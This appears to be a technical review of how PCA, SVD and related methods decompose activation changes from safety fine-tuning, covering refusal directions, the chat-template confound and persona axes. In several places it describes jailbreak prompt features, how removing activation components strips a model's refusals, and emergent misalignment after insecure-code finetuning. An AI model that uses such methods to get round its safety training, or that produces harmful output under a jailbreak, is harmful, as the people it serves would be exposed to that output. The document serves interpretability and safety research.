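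The difference of means copes with rescaling much better than PCA does. In the first worked example of the previous section, the second moment was 1.1 along the concept's axis and 0.5 along the other. Doubling the second entry of every activation raises the 0.5 to 2, so uncentered SVD switches to the wrong axis, while the difference of means remains (1, 0). Yao and colleagues give the general reason, which is that averaging and subtracting require no inner product, but PCA needs one to rank directions by variance. They also work out which common measurements survive which changes of coordinates:

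| Change of coordinates | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | The span of a set of directions; whether one subspace contains another; exact rank |
| Rotation and uniform rescaling | All of the above, plus cosine similarity, the leading principal subspace and effective rank |
| Rotation only | All of the above, plus lengths and the size of a steering intervention |

Even moving the origin can change the measured angles. In *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026), the angles between interacting concepts from different clusters mostly reflected how the clusters were arranged overall until the researchers subtracted the mean.

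Park and colleagues propose choosing the inner product by meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. English-to-French and male-to-female are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, while English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not. A causal inner product is one that makes all causally separable concepts perpendicular. To find one, they assume that if you pick a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept tells you little about its value on a separable one. This leads to a rule that Nguyen and Leng write as

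⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the token vectors. It amounts to whitening them, which means rescaling them until they vary equally in every direction, and then using the ordinary inner product. In return, the direction that measures a concept and the direction that changes it become the same vector, which ordinary geometry doesn't guarantee.

It is hard to know whether the resulting right angles reflect anything about the model. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that later orthogonality results of this kind are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". The version of *Intricacies* on the forum LessWrong adds that the definition of a causal inner product allows a rule that makes every pair of different vectors perpendicular. No inner product can do that, since a nonzero vector is never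 perpendicular to twice itself. But a weaker form of the objection holds. For any set of concept vectors in which none is a combination of the others, some inner product makes them all perpendicular, even if the concepts are related.

A useful test therefore checks whether the vectors for related concepts are not perpendicular. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (2026) includes such a test, using a later method by Park and others that whitens the activations themselves. That method predicts that a parent concept's vector is perpendicular to the difference between the child's vector and the parent's (as "polygon" is the parent of "triangle"), so their cosine should be 0. In two reasoning models it was about −0.67 for real parents and −0.70 for unrelated concepts chosen at random. If the vectors have equal lengths, a concept's cosine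 similarity is roughly 0.1 with its parent and 0.02 with a random concept. After whitening, almost all the concept vectors were nearly perpendicular to each other, whether or not the concepts were related.

There is also some support for using ordinary lengths and angles. Many transformers divide each activation by its overall size before passing it to a layer. A rotation preserves that size and an uneven stretch doesn't, so the architecture itself uses ordinary lengths. Retraining provides some evidence too. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) trained a small transformer from five random seeds and applied a sparse autoencoder from the first model to the others. The autoencoder reconstructed their activations badly, in some cases much worse than a constant guess would. After the researchers rotated each model's activations to match the first model's, the same autoencoder explained 98–99% of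 the variance. In this small model, then, the angles between directions were largely reproducible, even though the individual axes varied with the seed.

### Assumptions that fix the axes

Rotation ambiguity goes away if we know the factors have a property that a rotation would destroy. Suppose each factor in the 60-degree example is absent from most pairs. Most differences then involve one factor or neither, and a scatter plot shows two streaks, one along a and one along b. Anyone looking at the plot could draw the right axes, but PCA doesn't use the streaks because it depends only on variances and covariances.

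Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this to find a and b. It first whitens the data, which moves the two streaks to 45 degrees on either side of the first axis. It then rotates the axes until the strengths along them are as non-Gaussian as possible, which lines the axes up with the streaks. Reversing the whitening recovers a and b, still 60 degrees apart. The method fails if both factors are Gaussian because, as Maxwell showed in 1860, the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables that looks the same after every rotation.

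Comon proved in 1994 that independent component analysis (ICA) determines the factors up to their order, signs and lengths under certain conditions. The data must be a linear mixture of the factors, with no more factors than dimensions, and no factor's direction can be a linear combination of the others. The factors' strengths must be statistically independent, and at most one of them can be Gaussian.

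Varimax, which Kaiser introduced in 1958, rotates the axes to maximize the variance of the squared scores, so that each data point scores high on a few axes and close to zero on the rest. Rohe and Zeng proved that, with unlimited data, varimax finds the true factors up to order and sign if the data points are independent draws from one distribution and the factors are independent of each other, have variance 1 (which only sets their units), and have heavier tails than a Gaussian. They also proved that a factor is sparse enough to have such tails if it is exactly zero in more than five-sixths of the data.

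Rohe and Zeng demonstrated varimax on a table recording which words appear in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles. The leading components showed diagonal streaks, and varimax lined them up with the axes. Rohe and Zeng used some judgment in choosing the components. They computed 50, discarded 12 that a few unusual articles dominated, and kept eight because of a gap in the singular values.

In Rohe and Zeng's proof, varimax has to rotate the components' scores, scaled to equal variance. If researchers rotate the perpendicular directions instead, they get another perpendicular pair, which can't be a and b. The method also requires centering, because uncentered factors are generally not orthogonal even when they are independent. Centering activation differences removes the difference of means (see the previous section), but Rohe and Zeng give a formula for adding the factor averages back.

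The heavy tails that varimax needs are plausible in ordinary text, since most concepts are absent from most sentences, but they are much less plausible in a contrast set. If half the prompts are harmful and half are harmless, harmfulness takes two values equally often, which gives it the lightest tails possible. Given two independent factors like that, varimax would mix them in equal parts instead of separating them. ICA can handle light tails if the version used looks for any departure from a Gaussian. With many factors, varimax may work poorly even if the tails are heavy. Han (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, derives conditions on the sample size, the number of factors and the heaviness of the tails under which varimax works or fails.

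The assumption that factors are independent is harder to justify, because requests about weapons are more often harmful than requests about gardening, and a contrast set built from a few templates adds further correlations. If two factors are correlated, ICA's best rotation can mix them. Superposition also violates ICA's limit on the number of factors, at least for activations from general text.

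Moran and Aragam describe another solution, which doesn't require non-Gaussian factors. It uses anchor features, which are measured quantities that each depend on only one factor. If every factor has at least two, they fix the axes. In the residual stream, an anchor would be a single entry that responds to only one concept, and there is little reason to expect one. Neurons are better candidates if Cammarata is right that most have one main function, although an anchor would also have to respond to nothing else.

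The most relevant theorem concerns activation differences and comes from *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in appeal, color and texture but share a shape and an object. The method encodes each activation difference as a list of concept changes, reconstructs the difference from the list, and limits the average number of nonzero entries.

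The theorem has four assumptions:

- Activations are a linear function of the concepts.
- The concepts that change within pairs have linearly independent directions, so there can't be more of them than dimensions. Concepts that never change within a pair cancel and don't count, which makes this much easier to satisfy than the same condition on whole activations.
- The changes in the data are varied enough to span all combinations of these concepts.
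- For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must between them include changes in all the others. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously.

Without the limit on nonzero entries, the first three assumptions identify the concepts only up to an arbitrary invertible mixture. Adding the fourth assumption and setting the limit to the true average number of changes leaves only the order and scale of the concepts undetermined, because mixing the concepts would make the lists less sparse. This result doesn't require the directions to be perpendicular or the concepts to be independent.

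The usual contrast set for refusal fails the fourth assumption, though, because every pair is meant to differ in refusal, so no pair holds refusal fixed while something else changes. If nothing but refusal changed within each pair, the difference of means would be enough to find the refusal direction. To use the theorem, researchers would have to add pairs that differ in topic, length or tone but not in refusal. The theorem also requires continuous sizes, which is an awkward fit for concepts that are simply on or off.

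In experiments on Gemma-2-2B, Joshi and colleagues measured how strongly the learned entries correlated with known concept labels, where 1 is a perfect correlation. They compared their method with GemmaScope, a set of ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on a large general dataset, and with linear probes trained on the labels.

| Dataset | Sparse Shift Autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
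| Word pairs with two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Biographies (gender and profession) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The method did best on simple word pairs, where the assumptions are easiest to meet. On refusal it was no better than GemmaScope, given a spread of 0.04 between runs. We can't tell from the low score which assumption failed, or whether training missed the best solution. The model may also not represent "refusal" as one concept, in which case even a perfect method would match the label poorly. Making the learned list longer than the number of changing concepts substantially lowered these scores but improved steering, so a better steering vector is not necessarily a better-identified concept.

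### The rotation control

We can also test whether a set of axes is special by rotating them and seeing if anything gets worse. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) did this for AlexNet, an image classifier. Earlier researchers had reported that random combinations of units were as interpretable as the units themselves. If so, naming individual units would be pointless.

Bau and colleagues used images labeled with objects, parts, textures, colors and other concepts. They called a unit a detector for a concept if the regions where it was most active overlapped enough with the regions bearing that label. They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer and repeated the test. The rotated axes detected 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units. The number fell steadily as the size of the rotation increased.

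The rotation discarded no information, since a later layer could undo it, so the loss of interpretability came only from changing the axes. At least for these units, the space as a whole did not explain why the individual axes were interpretable.

Researchers could run the same control on the principal components of a safety-related contrast. They would keep the subspace spanned by, say, the first ten components, randomly rotate the axes within it many times, and have judges label the original and rotated axes without knowing which were which. If the rotated axes got equally convincing names, the names would reflect the subspace as a whole or the judges' ingenuity rather than the individual components. No published study appears to have done this for safety components as of December 2026.

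Good scoring would be essential, because people and language models can find a theme in almost anything. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes a suitable test from work on rotated word vectors. A judge has to spot an intruder added to the top words for an axis, which is possible only if the other words have something in common. Automated scores need more care, because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that sparse autoencoder latents got similar scores whether the model was trained or had randomized weights.

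The AlexNet result may not carry over to principal components. AlexNet applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which gives the units' axes a special role. The residual stream has no such step, and principal components aren't the model's own axes anyway. Beating random rotations also wouldn't show that the components are better than other kinds of axes. In the 60-degree example, rotating the perpendicular axes only produces other perpendicular axes, so the components could be rated best in every comparison without the judges ever seeing a and b. A fairer test would include axes from ICA or from varimax on the scaled scores, which can meet at any angle.

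## Components of the change made by safety fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Several studies have decomposed the change it makes to a model and interpreted the components as parts of a safety mechanism. There is good evidence for one large component related to refusal, but much weaker evidence that the smaller ones are separate features.

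### From one direction to several

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on an artificial language. Each input combined a task (the equivalent of "design") with an object (the equivalent of "cycle" or "bomb"), and some combinations counted as unsafe. Safety training taught the model to answer every unsafe input with the same null token. After this training, the first principal component accounted for about 62% of the variance in activations on unsafe inputs, but only 12% on safe ones.

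They also ran an SVD on the change in a layer's weights. The leading input directions responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones. Successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around refusals, produced almost as little response as safe inputs. Scaling the weight change beyond its trained size made the weakest of the safety-trained models more robust to jailbreaks, so the change as a whole had a causal effect. In Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, activations on safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters.

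Pan and colleagues looked for structure beyond the dominant direction. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,300 harmful prompts, including many jailbreaks, and 1,300 harmless ones. The average harmfulness of its responses to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then fitted a linear map W at each layer and computed the SVD of W − I, as described earlier.

In the later layers, the first component predicted refusal about as well as a probe trained on labeled examples, even though the decomposition didn't use labels. The researchers then traced several components at layer 14 back to the words that contributed most to them. The first responded to the harmful subject of the request, the second to "Imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and the fifth to "ChatGPT", which often appears in role-play jailbreaks. The second component contributed negatively to the dominant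 component at layer 25, and the fifth contributed positively.

They also found that removing one minor component reduced refusal of one class of jailbreak prompts but not of the others, while removing a dominant component eliminated all the refusal behavior that the training had added. Neither intervention badly damaged the model. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 6.6 to 7.3 without the minor component and to 7.0 without the dominant one, compared with 7.1 for the original Llama model.

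Researchers still cite this work as evidence that safety has several dimensions. For example, *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) credits it with identifying multiple orthogonal safety directions and lists it among the reasons to doubt that a single direction controls refusal.

### Problems with the smaller components

SVD always produces orthogonal components, so their orthogonality is not evidence about the model. If the directions for hypothetical framing and role-play aren't perpendicular, at least one component must be a mixture, as in the earlier 60-degree example.

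The names of the components are based partly on one handcrafted prompt, which combines a fictional study, a mention of ChatGPT, a harmful topic and an instruction to begin with "Sure, I'm happy to help". Almost any direction would pick out some of these, since the prompt contains little else. Pan and colleagues describe the words as typical triggers from the training data, but they didn't run the rotation control described in the previous section.

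Their other argument for multiple features rests on a result that a single feature can also produce. As the first section described, the best of 100 components at each layer nearly matched the probe despite being almost perpendicular to it. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts are 40 standard deviations apart along one direction, and activations have the same amount of independent noise in every direction. Along any direction with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to that one, the two groups are still 4 standard deviations apart, so a threshold halfway between them classifies 98% of prompts correctly. A hundred perpendicular directions can all have a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the same vector. One feature would then give a hundred perpendicular predictors, so finding a good predictor among them doesn't help determine how many features there are.

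Real gaps are probably smaller than 40 standard deviations, but the low cosine similarities would still be unsurprising. The squares of a probe's cosine similarities with 100 perpendicular components add up to at most 1, so the average absolute cosine similarity can't exceed 0.1, even if the probe lies entirely within the components' subspace.

Pan and colleagues also offer a theorem that, if training has converged, every direction in the change contributes to the training objective. They argue that otherwise one could remove a useless direction without affecting performance, which would contradict convergence. This doesn't follow, because two models with equal performance can both be optimal, and the objective in the proof doesn't penalize useless directions. Even a correct version of the theorem would apply to every direction in the subspace, including arbitrary mixtures of the components,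 so it would give no reason to prefer the axes that SVD returns. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't guarantee interpretable features.

The selective effect of removing a minor component is better evidence, but it may have a simpler explanation. The affected prompts belonged to the class that the model learned to refuse least reliably. After training on 40 examples of each jailbreak, 17% of this class still succeeded, compared with 0–3% for the three other published attacks in the same table. If the model refused these prompts by only a small margin, even a modest disturbance would affect them first. One could test this by removing rotated mixtures of the minor components, or other directions that carry as much of the activation, but the paper reports no such control.

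Another of its interventions looks like a general disturbance. When the researchers removed most of the minor components at once, the model refused less often, but its activations on harmful prompts moved along the dominant component away from those on harmless prompts. If the model had only lost some cues that a request was harmful, the two sets of activations should have moved closer together.

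The dominance of the first component may partly reflect the output format. The appendix describes two versions of the model, one trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe instead of writing refusals, and one trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Effective rank, the number of components needed to account for a chosen share of the total squared size, kept rising in the DPO version but fell to 1 at the final layer of the labeling version, where one direction is enough to choose between two labels.

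### The chat-template confound

Pan and colleagues compared two chat models, but other studies compare a chat model with its base model, trained only to continue text. A chat model normally reads each prompt inside a chat template, a fixed set of markers showing who is speaking, while the base model reads the bare text. Subtracting their activations therefore mixes the effect of safety training with the effect of the markers.

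Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, tries to separate the two effects with four comparisons:

- **Naive:** the chat model with the template, minus the base model without it.
- **Template-controlled:** the chat model minus the base model, both with the template.
- **Within the chat model:** the chat model with the template, minus the same model without it.
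- **Control-subtracted:** the template-controlled difference on each harmful prompt, minus the average template-controlled difference on harmless prompts. Economists call this a difference-in-differences.

Nakamura used 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless factual questions, and recorded activations at the last token of each prompt. The table gives the effective rank on harmful prompts, then the cosine similarity between the first component and the refusal direction. The effective rank is the number of components needed to account for 95% of the squared size of the differences. The refusal direction is the chat model's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. All figures are averages over layers.

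| Comparison | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 46 / 0.32 | 34 / 0.37 | 34 / 0.18 |
| Template-controlled | 12 / 0.34 | 17 / 0.39 | 16 / 0.18 |
| Within the chat model | 54 / – | 60 / – | 40 / – |
| Control-subtracted | 41 / 0.77 | 43 / 0.86 | 59 / 0.50 |

The naive comparison inflated the effective rank by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9 relative to the template-controlled one. Nakamura attributes this to formatting, which is probably right. The template presumably ends every prompt with the same marker, while a prompt without the template ends with its own last word or punctuation mark. The naive comparison may therefore simply be subtracting activations at different tokens, with a mismatch that varies from prompt to prompt.

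Matching the template could also lower the effective rank for a reason unrelated to safety training. The base model's training data contained few or no template markers, so the markers may shift all its activations by a similar amount. A large constant shift makes the differences look more concentrated.

Formatting and safety may not be completely separable. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that, in several families of chat models, information about whether a request is harmful is concentrated at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) used a sparse dictionary to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and also found that template tokens are important to the chat model's new features. Nakamura's comparison within the chat model, which should isolate formatting, therefore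 probably includes some safety processing.

### What effective rank measures

The template-controlled differences have an effective rank of 12–17 in a space of about 4,000 dimensions, mostly because of a single average shift. When Nakamura subtracted that shift before running the SVD, the effective rank rose to 76–80, so the low rank is weaker evidence of a compact safety mechanism than it seems.

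The 95% cutoff explains why the increase is so large. If the average shift accounts for 80% of the squared size, the other components have to cover only 15 of the remaining 20 percentage points, or 75%. After centering, they have to cover 95% of those 20 points. An 80% share is realistic, since one component was enough to reach that level in the middle layers of Llama and Gemma.

The control-subtracted comparison removes much of the shift that harmful and harmless prompts share, and its effective rank is 41–59. In Llama, the effective rank of the template-controlled activations is 12 if the researcher subtracts no average, 41 if they subtract the average for harmless prompts and 78 if they subtract the average for harmful prompts, and none of these numbers is a count of safety mechanisms.

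Large average shifts in activations may be common after finetuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports such shifts, which the researchers suspect come from overfitting. Consistent with this, removing the shift made the finetuned models worse at predicting their training data but better at predicting unrelated text. The researchers warn that models finetuned on narrow data may be unrealistic stand-ins for chat models, so the shifts in Nakamura's models could have a different cause.

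The centered figures could also rise with more data. With 200 prompts, the centered rank can't exceed 199, and Nakamura checked the effect of sample size only without centering. In one layer of Llama, the uncentered rank was 9 with 50 prompts, 16 with 100 and 17 with 200, so it had nearly leveled off. The centered rank may not have, because it depends on many smaller components, which usually take more data to estimate.

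Nakamura also shows that low effective rank isn't specific to safety. Differences involving unrelated concepts (English versus French, and questions versus statements) had effective ranks of about 31–37 in Llama and Gemma. The harmless questions alone had effective ranks of 24 in Llama, 34 in Gemma and 18 in Qwen. The harmful prompts had lower effective ranks than any of these, but they were all requests for help with wrongdoing, and prompts that resemble each other may need fewer components regardless of what safety training did.

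Nakamura tested the effective rank measure on a case where the answer was partly known, using a small network with 128 hidden units trained on a yes-or-no task. The safety constraint required the network to answer 0 whenever the first three inputs were all greater than 1, and Nakamura imposed it in three ways. Adding a single steering direction gave an effective rank of 1, ordinary finetuning gave about 22, and finetuning with an extra term that rewarded high rank gave 42–51. The measure put the methods in the expected order, although only the steering direction had a rank known in advance.

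In the same experiment, effective rank did not determine how well a network withstood the removal of components. Two networks both had an effective rank of about 51, but differed in how strongly training had rewarded high rank. After Nakamura removed the 40 largest components, one satisfied the constraint every time and the other only 10% of the time. The network that always satisfied it had done so only 86% of the time before the removal. This improvement suggests that some of its apparent robustness came from a tendency to answer 0 when damaged, since always answering 0 satisfies the constraint.

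In language models, effective rank may depend partly on how refusals are worded in the training data. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a one-billion-parameter model using stable rank, a related measure that divides the total squared size by the squared size along the largest component. A table can record the first word of each refusal, with one row per training example, one column per possible first word, and a 1 in the matching column. The table's stable rank is 1 divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common word. It is 1 if every refusal starts with the same word, and 4 if the refusals are split equally among four words.

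Labunets tested whether this variety carries over to activations by finetuning the model to refuse harmless chemistry questions, with the refusals starting with between 1 and 16 different first words. More varied openings gave the activation differences a higher stable rank and made refusal depend less on any single direction. The prompts stayed the same, so how the model represents harm can't explain the trend. The result comes from a single small model, but it makes the dominant directions in the earlier studies look less surprising, since Jain and colleagues' artificial model answered every unsafe input with one null token, and one of Pan and colleagues' models had only two possible labels.

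How concentrated refusal is in the first few components also depends on the training method. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) found that perturbing activations during training concentrated refusal in the first two SVD components more than ordinary safety fine-tuning did. A low rank found in one model, trained one way, is therefore not evidence that refusal naturally has one or two parts.

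### How much the refusal direction result proves

Matching the template lowered the effective rank but hardly changed the first component, whose cosine similarity to the refusal direction stayed between 0.18 and 0.39. Subtracting the control shift raised that similarity to between 0.50 and 0.86. Nakamura describes this as recovering the refusal direction, but part of the agreement follows from algebra.

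Write c_H and c_N for the chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and b_H and b_N for the base model's. The average of the control-subtracted differences is

(c_H − b_H) − (c_N − b_N) = (c_H − c_N) − (b_H − b_N)

The term c_H − c_N is the refusal direction, so the average is the refusal direction minus the base model's contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. Because the SVD is uncentered, its first component tends to align with this average when the average is large.

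If the base model didn't distinguish the two kinds of prompts, the average would be exactly the refusal direction. If the base model's contrast between them were equally long but perpendicular to the refusal direction, the cosine similarity between the average and the refusal direction would still be 0.71. The higher cosines show that subtracting the control removed a large shift unrelated to refusal. But they don't show that the refusal direction was rediscovered independently, because both calculations use the same contrast in the same chat model.

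### Size is not causal importance

Nakamura also removed the largest template-controlled components while the models responded to 100 new harmful prompts. With three components removed, the refusal rate fell from 97% to 80% in Llama, from 96% to 54% in Qwen, and from 99% to 0% in Gemma. Removing three random directions left the refusal rate at 94% or higher in every model.

In Llama, a component's size was a poor guide to its effect. Removing only the largest component lowered the refusal rate to 84%. Removing only the second-largest gave 99%, slightly above the baseline, and removing only the third, fourth or fifth gave 94%. Differences of two or three points are within the noise for 100 prompts, so none of the second through fifth components had a clear effect by itself.

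The effects of removing components from Llama weren't additive either. Refusal was 80% with three components removed, rose to 92% with five removed, and fell to 10% with twenty removed. The rise might be partly noise, because the confidence intervals for three and five components overlap slightly. Still, Llama's second component by singular value was not its second most important safety feature. In Qwen, refusal fell steadily as Nakamura removed more components, and in Gemma removing a single component was enough.

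The reason refusal fell is less clear. The template-controlled components mostly reflect a shift that also occurs on harmless prompts, so removing them may disrupt the model's general behavior as a chat assistant. Removing random directions is a weak control for this, because a random direction carries very little of the activation. The scoring doesn't rule this out either, because responses were scored by whether they contained any of 15 typical refusal phrases, so an incoherent response would count as a failure to refuse. This scoring was checked against a language-model judge only for Llama.

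These results come from one author's tests of 200 harmful prompts on models of 7–9 billion parameters, and the figures may differ in larger models. The three families already differ enough to rule out a universal number of refusal components.

### The same component on different datasets

If a component represents a safety mechanism, it should appear on different kinds of harmful text and not on harmless text. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, tested the first half of this prediction. Earlier research found that finetuning a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. Giordani argues that the finetuning erodes the model's earlier alignment instead of creating new bad behavior. Giordani looked for a mechanism that insecure code and harmful conversation might share.

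Giordani took the final-layer activations of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B before and after instruction tuning and ran an SVD on the differences for each dataset. The second component on insecure code was very similar to the first component on harmful chat responses. Giordani concludes that both depend on the same internal direction, and that weakening it in one domain would weaken it in the other.

However, the SVD comparison didn't include a harmless dataset, so the shared direction might appear on any text. Giordani considers it significant that the direction isn't the first component on both datasets, as it would be if it were just the most obvious shift. But code may have a large shift of its own, in which case a general effect of instruction tuning could be the first component on conversations and the second on code.

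Results in the appendices support this more mundane explanation. When Giordani replaced the harmful responses with refusals of the same requests, the strongest match became strongly negative. The signs of singular vectors are arbitrary, so this reversal alone does not support Giordani's interpretation that the direction opposes refusal. But a similar axis appeared whether the assistant complied or refused, which is odd for a direction specific to misbehavior.

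In a separate analysis, Giordani used average activation differences between the base and instruction-tuned models. In the later layers, the model finetuned on insecure code drifted back toward the base model on harmless code and factual questions as well as harmful text. Giordani reasonably explains this by noting that instruction tuning affects all inputs. That explanation is consistent with the erosion hypothesis, but it means the direction of these differences reflects instruction tuning in general.

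Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, included the missing comparison with harmless training, though they studied changes in weights rather than activations. They took the largest singular directions of the weight change from base to aligned models, then finetuned the aligned models on either math problems or harmful responses. Keeping only the part of the new weight change that lay within the alignment directions preserved more of the learned math skill or harmfulness than keeping an equal share in random directions. The same pattern held in five Llama and Qwen models, including when they replaced general alignment with training only on safe responses. The leading directions were therefore ones along which training has large effects, whether harmful or harmless.

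Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main subspaces of activations on math problems and two sets of harmful prompts. The two harmful sets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with the math problems. This result doesn't establish their conclusion that safety isn't linearly separable, because two groups can share all their high-variance directions and still differ clearly along a low-variance one. A probe would find that difference, but a comparison of leading components would miss it.

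## Components found across personas and emotions

The best case for a meaningful first component comes from work on personas, the characters a language model can play. Lu and colleagues computed principal components of average activations across hundreds of roles. They called the main axis of variation the Assistant Axis, after the helpful character that chat models play by default.

### The persona study

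Lu and colleagues worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Sonnet 4 helped them list the 275 roles and wrote five instructions for each. Asking 240 questions under each instruction gave 1,200 answers per role. A language-model judge then sorted the answers into those that fully played the role, those that partly played it while still identifying as an AI, and those that didn't play it.

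The researchers averaged middle-layer activations over the tokens of the answers, separating answers that fully played a role from those that partly did, so one role could produce two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". This gave 448 role vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama. After centering, it took 4 components to explain 70% of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. On ordinary chat responses, the persona components explained only 19–34% of the variance in activations, and the rest probably reflects content and syntax.

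The first component runs from characters such as "bard", "ghost" and "leviathan" to roles such as "evaluator", "reviewer" and "consultant". Lu and colleagues then located the model's default behavior on each component, using an average activation that was not among the role vectors. It was only 3% of the full range from one end of the first component, but 27–50% from the nearest end on the next nine. This is good evidence for their interpretation, because the PCA did not force the default Assistant to the end of any component.

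The table shows how strongly roles' positions on each component correlate between models, and gives the same figures for the repeat analysis with character traits.

| Component | Roles, Qwen and Llama | Roles, Gemma and either other model | Traits, any two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | above 0.92 | above 0.92 | above 0.81 |
| Second | 0.89 | below 0.61 | above 0.70 |
| Third | 0.56 | near 0 | above 0.72 |

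For roles, agreement between models falls quickly after the first component. Lu and colleagues interpret the second component as collective versus individual in Qwen and Llama, but as informal versus systematic in Gemma, and they put question marks after the labels they give the third. Some of this disagreement could come from rotation ambiguity, if the models share a subspace but differ in how variance is spread within it. Comparing whole subspaces would test that. Agreement is much better for the later trait components, so the decline isn't a general property of how these models represent character.

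### Steering and activation capping

Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to adopt another identity. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally answered that it was Qwen. With steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

Lu and colleagues also used 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign the model a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. The prompts produced harmful responses 65–89% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the harmful questions alone. Steering toward the Assistant lowered the rate considerably, and the model usually gave a harmless answer rather than refusing.

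Since constant steering can damage other abilities, the researchers developed activation capping, which changes an activation only when it strays too far from the Assistant:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is a threshold. If h·v is 3 and τ is 5, the minimum is −2, so the update adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. If h·v is 7, the minimum is 0 and the activation stays the same. The researchers set τ close to the average projection of default Assistant responses.

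They capped activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful responses to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, and performance didn't drop on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, gives the reduction as "roughly 50%" in its summary. They chose these settings after comparing many others on the same jailbreaks and tests, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic. They also don't report results for capping or steering along random directions, which would help show whether the effects are specific to this axis or would follow from any comparable disturbance.

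The axis also has some predictive value. In Qwen, the researchers assigned a role in the first turn of a conversation and made a harmful request in the second. The first response's position along the axis correlated at 0.39–0.52 with the rate of harmful second responses, accounting for 15–27% of the variance. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful responses. Distance from the Assistant is therefore a poor guide to which other character the model has adopted.

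It is less clear whether the axis measures a lasting persona. In simulated conversations, therapy-like discussions and philosophical discussions about AI moved the models away from the Assistant, while coding generally didn't. The user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variance in the next response's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variance in how far that position had moved since the previous response. The position may therefore mostly reflect the topic and style of the current exchange. This would matter little for monitoring, but it would weaken a claim that the model has "drifted" into another character and stayed there.

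### Two axes up to 45 degrees apart

The Assistant Axis is the contrast between the default Assistant and the average role, not the first component itself. At the middle layer, the axis and the first component could be up to 45 degrees apart, and at that angle only half of the squared length of either vector lies along the other. At other layers, the only reported bound is a cosine similarity above 0.60, which allows an angle of up to 53 degrees.

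These similarities are far too high to be chance in a space of thousands of dimensions. But the two axes are still different directions, and similar steering results don't show which one is the cause. Suppose only movement along the contrast affects behavior. A push of length 1 along a first component 45 degrees away moves the activation by 0.71 along the contrast, so a push about 1.4 times as long has the full effect. Anyone who tries a range of strengths would therefore see both axes work. The same would be true if the cause were a third direction between them.

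The two axes differed in some tests. In both Qwen and Llama, capping along the first component reduced harmful responses less than capping along the contrast. And in Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier model of the same size as Llama 3.3 70B, the default Assistant wasn't at either end of the first component. These results give Lu and colleagues good reason to recommend the contrast for other models. Their original abstract describes the Assistant Axis as the leading component of persona space, but their ICML 2026 conference abstract doesn't mention components.

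The contrast has an advantage over PCA because it uses information about which responses came from the default Assistant. PCA finds the same axis only if the chosen roles vary most in how Assistant-like they are.

### The influence of the roles and the text

The direction of greatest variation depends partly on which characters are in the list. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the characters, which determined how many of each kind the dataset contained. A list of 275 professions might have no component running from consultants to ghosts. All three models received the same roles, instructions and questions, so the correlation above 0.92 is evidence that they process the same material similarly, but it doesn't test whether another list would give the same first component.

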